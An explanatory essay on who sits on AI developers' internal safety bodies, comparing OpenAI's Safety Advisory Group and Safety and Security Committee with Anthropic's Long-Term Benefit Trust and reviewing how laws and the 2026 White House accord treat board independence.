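# Who should sit on an AI developer's internal safety board: composition relative to management

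## What an internal safety board is and how it can differ from management

An internal safety board is a group inside an AI developer that reviews whether the company's models are safe to train, use or release. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced two such boards with quite different memberships within four months. On May 28, 2024, its directors formed a Safety and Security Committee of nine people. OpenAI (2024) listed four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. TechCentral counted Altman as an employee instead, making three directors and six employees. On September 16, the company announced a successor that had four directors and did not include Altman. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) calls the new version "an independent Board oversight committee".

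Fortune (2024) interpreted Altman's removal from the committee as a response to worries about conflicts of interest. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment on it, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. The change was real but smaller than the word "independent" might suggest. Only the chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was new. Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman had sat on the committee since May, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, since June. The committee no longer included OpenAI employees, but employees would brief it on safety tests. The committee still exists, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, announced in September 2026 that he was joining it (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

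### Who appoints, pays and dismisses whom

Management means the chief executive and the other executives, who run the company from day to day. The board of directors has authority over them. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, the central rule of the state's corporate law is that the board either manages the company or directs those who do.

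In a corporation, stockholders elect the directors, the directors choose the chief executive, and the executives hire and manage everyone else, as Anthropic summarizes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account of its own governance. Those who appoint someone can usually dismiss them too. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director without giving a reason. The board sets its own members' pay unless the company's charter or bylaws restrict this. An executive may also hold a seat on the board, which is how Altman could sit on a committee that reviewed his own company's work.

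A board committee is a group of directors to whom the board delegates part of its work. In Delaware, it consists only of directors and can use the board's powers to the extent the board allows. OpenAI's committee of May 2024 was a hybrid by that standard, because five of its members were not directors. It could only make recommendations to the full board.

Stockholders formally choose the directors who oversee the chief executive, but the sitting board or a nomination committee usually finds and proposes the candidates. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, treats this as a proper task of the board in its principles of corporate governance. A chief executive with influence over the board may therefore have some say in who its members are. Ordinary investors also don't always have final control. For example, a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's company.

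### Three kinds of safety body

A safety body is any group in a company's governance that reviews the safety of its models. The lowest-ranking kind is a management safety group, which consists of employees who are appointed by executives and report to them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of staff, whom OpenAI did not name in the document that introduced the group. A board safety committee consists of directors, as OpenAI's has since September 2024. A company can have both. According to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for an internal team and an independent board committee.

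Anthropic has an outside trust whose five trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove a growing part of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. When the drug-company executive Vas Narasimhan joined the board in 2026, Anthropic said that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. The trustees also advise the company on risk, but Anthropic expects its board to make the major decisions about models, so the trust influences those decisions through its advice and its choice of directors.

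### Five ways to resemble management or differ from it

A safety body has a mirrored composition when its members share management's background, appointer, pay and sources of information, and a contrasting composition when they differ in one or more of these. Few bodies are purely one or the other, so it helps to consider each factor separately.

Board members have reason to fear displeasing whoever controls their appointment and removal. In a management safety group, executives control both. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, argue that a board is more independent if it fills its own vacancies, because otherwise the company can steer it over time. They also want removal to require a special majority and a special reason, which should never be the substance of a member's decision. Anthropic's trust partly meets these conditions. The company's board chose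 the first trustees, and sitting trustees now select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic".

Companies often pay directors in shares so that directors gain when stockholders gain. On a safety board, this creates a conflict of interest, because a member with shares stands to lose money if a delayed release lowers the company's value. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. Another option is a flat fee. Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, paid the members of its AI ethics board $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended. A flat fee removes the stake in the share price, though a member may still want to keep the fee. A company can also use the board's budget to put pressure on it, so Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding of the kind Meta uses for its Oversight Board, the outside body that rules on Facebook and Instagram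 content. Meta pays several years' money into a trust in advance.

Most rules on independence measure employment and social ties. A member is formally independent if they pass the rule's test, which usually requires that they don't work for the company and have no material business tie to it. The OECD would add family and other close ties to management. It also suggests that rules list qualities that make independent judgment more likely, as well as disqualifications. This seems sensible, because a test based only on jobs and contracts will pass an old friend of the chief executive.

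A safety board can benefit from sharing management's technical expertise. Someone who has trained large models can notice which test is missing from a safety evaluation. Board members can also have technical knowledge without being employees, as Kolter does at OpenAI. His colleagues on the 2024 committee included a former general counsel of Sony and a retired general, who could be expected to notice other things. But members whose expertise differs from management's may also just have less of it. Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal knowledge, and they point out that people with the relevant knowledge are scarce.

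A safety board can also differ from management in its sources of information, though this difference is probably the easiest to overlook. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers and employees, so a director can meet her legal duties while seeing mostly what management shows her. Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, gives the example of a head of research who plays down the risks of a release to the board because the release would benefit their career. Managers can do this without lying, by delaying a document or putting the important page in the middle of a very long one. Schuett proposes an internal audit team that checks how well the company manages risk and reports directly to the board, without interference from senior management. The board can also learn from whistleblowers, though Schuett and colleagues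 warn that such reports may err towards the negative.

A safety board can differ from management in some respects and resemble it in others. Suppose a developer appoints three outside engineers to review its releases. None of them has worked for the company, done business with it or met its executives socially, so all three pass any ordinary test of formal independence. But the chief executive picked them and decides each year whether to renew their terms. The company pays them in shares. They learned their trade on the same sort of models as the company's researchers, and before each decision they read a summary by the head of research. This committee differs from management in its employment and social ties but resembles it in every other respect.

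Now suppose the company's testers checked whether a model could help with cyberattacks, but never gave it the software tools that customers will have. They found little, and the summary gives the low score. The engineers are used to the same tests and may well not ask about the tools. If one of them does ask, a delay could cost her money and perhaps her seat. Their review is duplicative, meaning that it tends to repeat the errors of the first review. A complementary review catches errors that the first tends to miss. A single change might be enough to make the engineers' review complementary, such as adding a tester who works for the committee and not for the head of research.

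Duplicative review can still catch simple mistakes. Schuett and colleagues concede that most ethics boards "support, complement, or duplicate existing efforts", but they think an extra safety net is worth the inefficiency when the stakes are high. They also see a risk that other teams will do their own checks less carefully because they count on the board.

### Composition and power

Who sits on a safety body and what the body can do are separate questions. A body may have the power only to advise, or to delay a release, or to veto it. OpenAI changed both membership and powers in 2024. The committee with Altman on it could make recommendations, while the committee without him can, along with the full board, delay a release until the company has dealt with the safety concerns. Because both changed at once, it would be hard to tell from the two committees' records which change caused any difference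 between them.

A safety board may have no power, however well its members are chosen. Schuett and colleagues think it is very difficult, if not impossible, to make a group of employees' decisions legally binding on the company, so such a group depends on good relations with executives or directors. An outside board can bind the company by contract, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring it is still liability for breach of contract. Members can also go public or resign. But a board's composition makes no difference to a decision the company never brings to it. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of Axon's ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first.

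Anthropic's trust raises the same issue at a higher level. Its trustees are paid differently from management, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defends this as a failsafe for an experimental design. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an older critique, objects that the company had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trust has since appointed a majority of the board, which weakens the critique's point about unused powers somewhat. Its objection to the supermajority still applies, at least on the terms that Anthropic first described.

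A group of employees might hold a formal veto but rarely use it, because the executives whose plans they would block decide their promotions.

### Two errors, and the case for each side

A committee misses a hazard when it approves an unsafe model, and raises a false alarm when it delays or refuses a safe one. A committee that refused every model would never miss a hazard, but no developer would keep it for long, so a fair comparison of two committees has to count both errors. False alarms are harder to count, because an accident may reveal a missed hazard, while people have little chance to learn that an unreleased model was safe.

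A warning that delays a release isn't necessarily a false alarm. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks an internal audit team would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods and might have delayed the release by weeks or months more. He thinks such a delay would benefit society and possibly the company too. Alphabet's market value fell by $100 billion after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

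The best argument for mirrored composition is that reviewing an advanced model takes knowledge that few people outside the developers have. Insiders know which test results to doubt and whom to ask about them. Executives may be franker with colleagues they trust and more willing to accept an unwelcome answer from them. Insiders also work quickly because they already know the company. Axon's ethics board met officially twice a year, with informal contact in between, and a board on that schedule would probably struggle to keep up with a developer that releases models every few months.

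Those who favor a board that differs from management can accept most of this. They argue that insiders' knowledge comes with blind spots, and that people with other training, or with their own source of information, will make different errors. They also want members who are free to say no. An employee who argues against a release is opposing her own managers, with little protection if they resent it, while an outsider with no shares and a secure term has much less to lose. According to the National Law Review, the general principle behind outside audits is that management should not be the only judge of whether its own controls work.

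Much of the disagreement is about why reviewers miss hazards. If they mostly fail to understand the evidence, replacing insiders with less knowledgeable outsiders will make matters worse. If they understand it but have reasons to approve anyway, or if everyone who ran the tests shares a mistaken assumption, adding more insiders won't help much. The same company could easily miss different hazards for different reasons.

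## Who sits on AI developers' safety bodies

Outsiders help oversee safety at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but at different levels. At OpenAI, a group of employees reviews each major model, and a committee of the nonprofit's directors can stop a release. At Anthropic, an outside trust chooses most of the board, and two of the directors form a safety and risk committee.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

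The Safety Advisory Group works under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. The framework covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. Before a release, staff run automated tests for these dangers and put the results in a report. Each test has a preset score at which the model may have reached a dangerous level. The group then decides whether it has, and can ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators.

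If the model needs safeguards, staff describe them in a second report. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them too weak and propose others. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so the group has to consider false alarms as well as missed hazards.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and he can reappoint them. OpenAI reasons that reappointment keeps experience in the group while turnover brings in fresh views. But a member who wants to stay also has to keep the approval of the person whose releases she reviews. OpenAI wants the group to have "a diversity of perspectives", though the framework doesn't list fields that members must come from or reserve a place for an outsider.

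The group only advises. The chief executive or his designate makes the final decision, can accept whatever risk remains, and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says can't "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

This is close to a purely mirrored composition, though two provisions soften it a little. First, the group can seek an independent opinion if it chooses. A biologist who knows little about AI but a lot about pathogens, for example, could well notice something the company's testers missed. Second, employees can report suspected breaches of the framework and request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, although OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive information from these summaries.

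The group depends heavily on the people who run the tests, because it mostly sees what they find. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the testers did lose their team, that could affect the group's work as much as a change in the group's membership.

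OpenAI has also sought outside expertise. In December 2025, it reported plans for a Frontier Risk Council that would bring experienced cyber defenders into close collaboration with its teams (Coulton, 2025). The council could improve the evidence available before a release decision, but because it would be advisory, the release wouldn't require its agreement.

The Safety Advisory Group's role comes from the Preparedness Framework, a company policy that OpenAI can change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI said the Preparedness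 Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates who see OpenAI's restructuring as a loss for the public, objects that the newer document is weaker. In particular, the campaign says the document doesn't make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether the safeguards are sufficient. California can penalize OpenAI for violating the newer document, but if the campaign has read it correctly, the company could bypass the group on these questions without risking that penalty.

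### The Safety and Security Committee since 2024

OpenAI's first Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024, relied on employees for technical knowledge. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, led it. Its members included the chief scientist (Jakub Pachocki) and the heads of security (Matt Knight), preparedness (Aleksander Madry), safety systems (Lilian Weng) and alignment science (John Schulman). These five could probably have answered almost any technical question about OpenAI's models, but they would also have been reviewing their own departments' work, and the chief executive sat on the committee with them. OpenAI promised to consult outside experts too, but one of the two it named, the former cybersecurity official Rob Joyce, already advised the company.

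The committee of September 2024 had the opposite problem. None of its four directors worked for OpenAI, but only Kolter was an AI researcher. D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer website Quora, and the other two came from law and the army. To understand the technical evidence, the committee had to rely mostly on Kolter, who served part-time, and on the employees it was overseeing.

The committee had a say in more than individual releases, because OpenAI planned to combine its safety rules into a single framework that the committee would approve. This could matter a great deal for complementary review, since approving the framework lets directors ask what the tests leave out instead of seeing only the results and having to trust the tests.

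### What the 2025 memorandum fixed

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms on which California's attorney general agreed not to object.

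Under the memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the company. The company must sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require changes or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

This last power makes complementary review possible. Suppose a model scores just below every threshold, but the tests omitted a tool that customers will have. The Safety Advisory Group could conclude that the model is below the dangerous level and recommend nothing further. The committee can still decide that the thresholds or the tests are inadequate for this model, without finding an error in how the group applied the thresholds.

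Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain finds this encouraging but points out that OpenAI hasn't said when or why the committee acted.

The memorandum also requires the committee's chair to be a director of the nonprofit and not of the company. Kolter, the chair, can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He receives everything regularly shared with that board, and anything else it gets about AI safety and security. According to Fortune (2025), he is the only person the memorandum names apart from the attorney general, Rob Bonta.

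These rights do more to keep the chair separate from the company's board than to ensure his expertise. The memorandum makes Kolter the chair at the time of the restructuring but doesn't require his successor to know anything about AI. His observer seat also gives him only the information the company's directors receive, so if an executive hides a failed test from the board, Kolter won't learn of it that way. The committee can demand reports from management under the Preparedness Framework, but it has to know what to ask for.

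The memorandum has few rules about the other members. The company's audit, pay and nominations committees must consist entirely of independent directors, but no such condition applies to the safety committee. Only its chair has to stay off the company's board. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but not before a change to its membership. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit's board could put Altman back on the committee. A September 2024 resolution setting out the committee's authority might prevent this, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

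The terms may rely more on directors' duties than on who the directors are. When the company's directors or the committee's members decide a safety question, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They must disregard stockholders' financial interests. This duty is stricter than the usual one for a public benefit corporation. It is also hard to enforce, because a director who worries about revenue can usually find a mission-related reason for the same vote.

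### Overlapping boards and outside ties

The nonprofit is supposed to control the company, yet the two boards have had almost the same members. When Not For Private Gain wrote its review, Kolter was the only director who sat on only one of them. Directors who sit on both must take yearly training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

Both attorneys general asked OpenAI to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement for at least two such directors, including the committee's chair. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but both serve on the company's board as well as the nonprofit's. Each runs a company that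 is a large enough customer for OpenAI to profile on its website.

Neither man is an employee, so each would pass a test based only on employment. The memorandum has a broader test for the company's board, a majority of which must be independent. An independent director can't be an employee or manager, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. But the board itself decides whether its members have such a relationship or interest. Not For Private Gain argues that a majority of the directors on the two boards have business ties to OpenAI or interests in the sector that could affect their judgment. It calls OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this point, but accepts that OpenAI meets a narrow definition of independence because Altman is the only manager on the board.

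The overlap also affects the committee's resources. Under the memorandum, the company must give the nonprofit the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. But the board may be slow to press this right, because most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for its grantmaking. When a lawyer asked Taylor at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part that ensures safety.

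A nonprofit can oversee safety without doing safety research, so Taylor's answer doesn't prove that the committee lacks support. But a committee of part-time directors with no analysts of its own will struggle to check a technical report that took a large team weeks to write. Even a few staff reporting to the committee might help more than another director.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano changed the committee's balance of expertise when he joined in September 2026. If none of the 2024 members has left, two of its five members are now AI researchers. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, from 2017 to 2021. He also contributed to the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers.

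He sits on the nonprofit's board and is a non-voting observer on the company's, so he seems to be the second nonprofit-only director that Delaware asked for. California's slightly different wording requires "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, to serve only on its board. A new director with no seat on the company's board seems to serve the purpose just as well, although "current", read literally, might refer to someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025. Not For Private Gain doesn't read it so narrowly.

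A strict rule against former employees could have excluded Christiano, one of the people best able to understand the evidence. He resembles OpenAI's management in his technical training and some of his professional history, and he may know several of the people whose work he will review. But he left OpenAI five years before joining the committee, and he has openly criticized the industry's readiness. In his statement on joining, he wrote that there is a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices.

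A company's overseer rarely begins with a public statement of this kind. It makes silent agreement more damaging to his reputation, an effect that no test of formal independence would measure, but it doesn't guarantee that he'll vote against a release.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power over models than OpenAI's committee but more power over who runs the company. Its power over the board comes from a single share, called Class T, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, an account of the prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself. It would have to do so through the directors it elects.

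OpenAI's committee can hold back one model and let everything else continue. If Anthropic's trustees thought a release was unsafe and the board disagreed, the trustees could give advice or start replacing directors. Replacing directors is a drastic response to one decision, and trustees might reasonably save it for a pattern of bad decisions, though the threat could still make directors listen.

Anthropic wants the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust to know about fields such as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who made his career in global health, chairs the trust. Anthropic has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, an economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve, as a trustee.

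One unnamed person familiar with the matter told the reporter Cory Weinberg that the trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety, and that they earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and get no shares. A trustee could well want to keep a fee of that size, but since the trustees choose their own successors, none depends on the chief executive alone for her seat.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, concluded from the prospectus that the trust still looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The objection has some force, because trustees who can't judge a safety argument will have to rely on Anthropic's staff or on advisers. They may also find it hard to tell a director who understands AI risk from one who only talks about it well. And because the trustees choose new trustees, a group without this knowledge could keep choosing people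 who also lack it.

Anthropic's stated plan for the trust includes AI safety expertise, which partly answers the objection in principle. A defender could add that the trustees' main job is choosing directors, and that long experience of boards and public institutions may be more useful for that than the ability to read a model evaluation. This defense works only if the trust then elects some directors who have technical knowledge.

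### The founders' majority vote

Anthropic's seven founders control most decisions that the trust doesn't. Their company, Founder LLC, holds one Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Ordinary investors' Class A shares carry the other 49.9%, however many the public buys. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, each founder still at Anthropic gets one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides. Any four of the seven can therefore direct it, and the other founders could outvote Dario Amodei, the chief executive.

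The founders elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. A body outside management therefore appoints the majority of Anthropic's board, while a group that includes the chief executive and the president appoints the minority. The board mixes contrasting and mirrored composition. If directors voted according to who appointed them, the trust's directors would win, but directors rarely divide that way, and the founders know far more about the models.

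Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which have votes on special matters but no claim on profits. He says the number each employee gets is almost entirely proportional to the ordinary shares she has pledged to charity, so these votes mostly reflect shares whose proceeds she won't keep. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity.

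These pledges weaken the financial motive for overruling a cautious trust, but founders and employees might have other reasons to do so. People who have spent years on a model may sincerely believe, perhaps correctly, that releasing it is good for the world and that the trustees have misunderstood the evidence. But the trust was supposed to be useful when insiders are confident and mistaken, and insiders could still have the votes to overrule it then. Anthropic's earlier failsafe gave this power to a supermajority of stockholders, which investors might have dominated. The new arrangement protects the trust better from investors than from founders and employees.

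Anthropic's management also takes part in choosing directors. The trust is meant to provide independence, but because it controls a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement of an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. OpenAI's memorandum would forbid this at OpenAI, where the nominating committee must consist of independent directors.

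### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and of General Motors, and a senior official in the first Trump administration (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board*, 2026).

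Neither man is an Anthropic executive or made his name in AI research. Narasimhan may have the more relevant experience, because a drug company has to decide whether trial evidence is good enough to put a product on the market. He is presumably used to asking whether a trial tested the right patients for long enough, which is much like asking whether a safety test gave a model the right tools. Liddell's experience in finance and government is useful for other questions, such as whether a company's internal controls work.

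The committee's members have very different backgrounds from Anthropic's researchers, so they might well catch errors the researchers miss, but they could also fail to recognize a technical error that any of the researchers would spot. Because the committee has only two members and neither is an AI researcher, it will need advisers it can trust to disagree with management. OpenAI's committee has a similar need, but Kolter and Christiano can at least check each other's technical judgment.

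Directors of the two companies also have different duties. Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's public purpose. They can consider what a delay would cost stockholders, while the members of OpenAI's committee must disregard it. Anthropic warns investors, however, that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term stockholder value.

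### How the bodies compare

The table compares OpenAI's two bodies with Anthropic's trust in the five ways a safety body can resemble or differ from management.

| | Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI) | Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI) | Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Chief executive or his designate, for one year | Board of the nonprofit | Sitting trustees, in consultation with Anthropic |
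| Pay | Employees of the company | No rule in the memorandum | Reportedly hundreds of thousands of dollars a year; no shares |
| Ties to the company | Employees | No current employees; one member worked there until 2021; conflict-of-interest policy not disclosed | No financial stake |
| Expertise | Safety testing and safeguards | AI research, law, the internet business, the military | Includes global health and economics; AI safety is among the fields Anthropic wants |
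| Information | Staff reports; outside opinions if the group asks | Management briefings; can demand reports; any dedicated staff not disclosed | Trustees reportedly often attend board meetings |

The trust differs from management most clearly in how its members are paid and appointed. OpenAI's committee has the better mix of AI expertise and members who aren't employees. All three bodies get most of their information about the models from the company that develops them. This dependence may be the hardest to remove, since outsiders can't inspect a model without the company's help.

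Staff who are willing to speak frankly can make up for some of this. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Their letter to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, argues that the way the company handled their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They add that safety staff had previously been free to disagree openly and to consult independent organizations.

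The letter gives one side of a dispute, and the people who wrote it have an obvious interest in how others see their dismissal. But the mechanism they describe is plausible whoever was right about the dismissals. Kolter can question the head of a safety team at a briefing, but if she thinks a candid answer could get her fired, his independence won't make her give one.

### Expertise and independence in the same people

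At OpenAI, most of the expertise is in the Safety Advisory Group and the teams that write reports for it, while most of the independence is in the Safety and Security Committee. Kolter and Christiano are meant to supply both expertise and independence. Two researchers can't repeat the work of a large testing department, but they may not need to, because they can ask why a test was designed the way it was and can often recognize an evasive answer.

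Anthropic keeps technical knowledge and independence further apart. The founders have the technical knowledge, but they manage the company and each hold more than 241 million of its shares. The trustees are independent, and the two members of the safety and risk committee bring experience from other industries. The trust could change this without being redesigned, by electing a director with a strong background in AI safety and no other position at Anthropic, whom the board could then add to the committee.

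Such people are scarce, and other institutions want them too. Christiano, the second AI researcher on OpenAI's committee, is also a senior technical advisor at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation disclosed that, because of his new role, he will recuse himself at the Center from all matters related to OpenAI and from evaluations of any company's models.

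## What agreements, laws and proposals ask of a board's membership

Most agreements and laws on AI safety call for controls, reports and audits, but let developers decide who sits on the body that reviews the results. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes slightly further and calls for an independent committee of directors. More detailed rules on membership come mostly from researchers' proposals.

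### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the accord on September 29, 2026, with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. He called it "morally binding", but Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it imposes no penalties and assigns no agency to check compliance.

The accord describes four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes in full. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks, and ensures they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the same controls. Finally, an "independent committee of the board of directors" receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors,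 and ensures the company deals with what they find.

The clause on the committee doesn't define "independent" or require any member to know about AI. The accord sets no qualifications or standards of independence for the outside auditor either. According to Mondaq, it also doesn't specify how the committee should operate or what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

Very different committees could therefore satisfy the clause. OpenAI's first Safety and Security Committee would presumably fail, because the chief executive sat on it. Anthropic's committee of two directors from other industries would probably pass, and so would a committee of AI researchers who had never worked for the company. A committee of three old friends of the chief executive might pass too. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the stockholders' votes, so even a director with no other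 tie to him depends on him for her seat.

At a December 3 meeting with officials, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The commitment on board committees is weaker, since each company only "will aim to" have its committee meet by January 31 to review compliance with the accord.

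The order of these dates could affect the committee's independence. If a company hires its auditor a month before the committee has to meet, management may well make the choice. An auditor who hopes for another contract from management has a reason to be lenient, and the committee would then rely on that auditor's report. For financial audits, by contrast, US law requires a listed company's audit committee, which consists of independent directors, to appoint the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work.

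The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use these meetings to agree on what independence means. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. But a shared definition of an independent director seems much less likely to harm competition than a shared release schedule.

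### What the laws require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer than the American state laws to regulating membership. Signing is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the chapter on safety and security, signatories agree to decide who oversees the management of severe, large-scale risks, who manages these risks day to day, who supports and monitors that work, and who assures the board that it is adequate. A company can give the oversight role to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.

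Under the arrangement the code presumes to be sufficient, the executive who supports and monitors risk management can't also run research or product development. This prevents the most obvious conflict, in which someone checks the risks of a product she has promised to deliver. But the code sets no test of independence for members of the oversight committee and doesn't require them to know anything about AI. Under the code, companies should also give the people responsible for managing and overseeing risk enough staff, money, computing power and information, which could help a committee more than a rule about its members' previous jobs.

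California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and which internal governance practices make sure staff follow it. The law doesn't say who should sit on a safety body, but it could make a company's own promises enforceable. If a developer wrote in its framework that two outside AI researchers would always sit on its safety committee, it could face a penalty for leaving those seats empty. It could still amend the framework, as long as it published the change and a justification. A cautious company lawyer might advise leaving promises about membership out of the framework.

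SB 53 does more to inform directors than to make them independent. Large developers must give employees who work on safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers internally. At least once a quarter, developers must share these reports and their responses with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. A director could learn this way about a failed test that the head of research had left out of a summary, but because reporting may be only quarterly, she might not learn of it until after the model's release.

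New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators first passed a version that required developers to name senior staff responsible for compliance, and the state then amended it to follow California's SB 53 closely. Naming a responsible person makes it easier to hold someone to account, but that person could still be reviewing her own department's work. Like SB 53, the act regulates what companies do and disclose, and lets them choose the members of any safety board.

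Illinois's SB 315 relies more on outside checks. Crowell & Moring contrasts Illinois, which requires safety audits, with other states that have introduced transparency plans and incident reports. California has since passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. These rules could improve the evidence that reaches a board, but requiring an audit doesn't determine which directors read it or whether they can understand it. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would combine internal risk management and corporate governance with independent evaluation.

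Lawmakers can regulate a board's membership, as US rules do for the risk committees of large banks and the boards that review medical research. One reason to wait before doing the same for AI is that a badly drawn rule could exclude reviewers like Christiano. The best argument against waiting is that companies will write the definition themselves in the meantime, and the accord leaves them largely free to do so.

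### Choosing members and counting votes

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier's paper on ethics boards is more detailed than any of these laws. It treats membership as one of five design choices, along with the board's responsibilities, legal structure, decision-making and resources. Its advice on vacancies and removal is meant to stop a company from gradually replacing critics with more agreeable members.

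The effect of a board's membership also depends on its voting rule. Suppose a board has six outsiders and three company executives, and needs a two-thirds majority to delay a release. If the executives all vote against a delay, all six outsiders must vote for it. Under a simple majority, five would be enough. A board that wants the executives' expertise could avoid much of this problem by letting them attend and answer questions without a vote.

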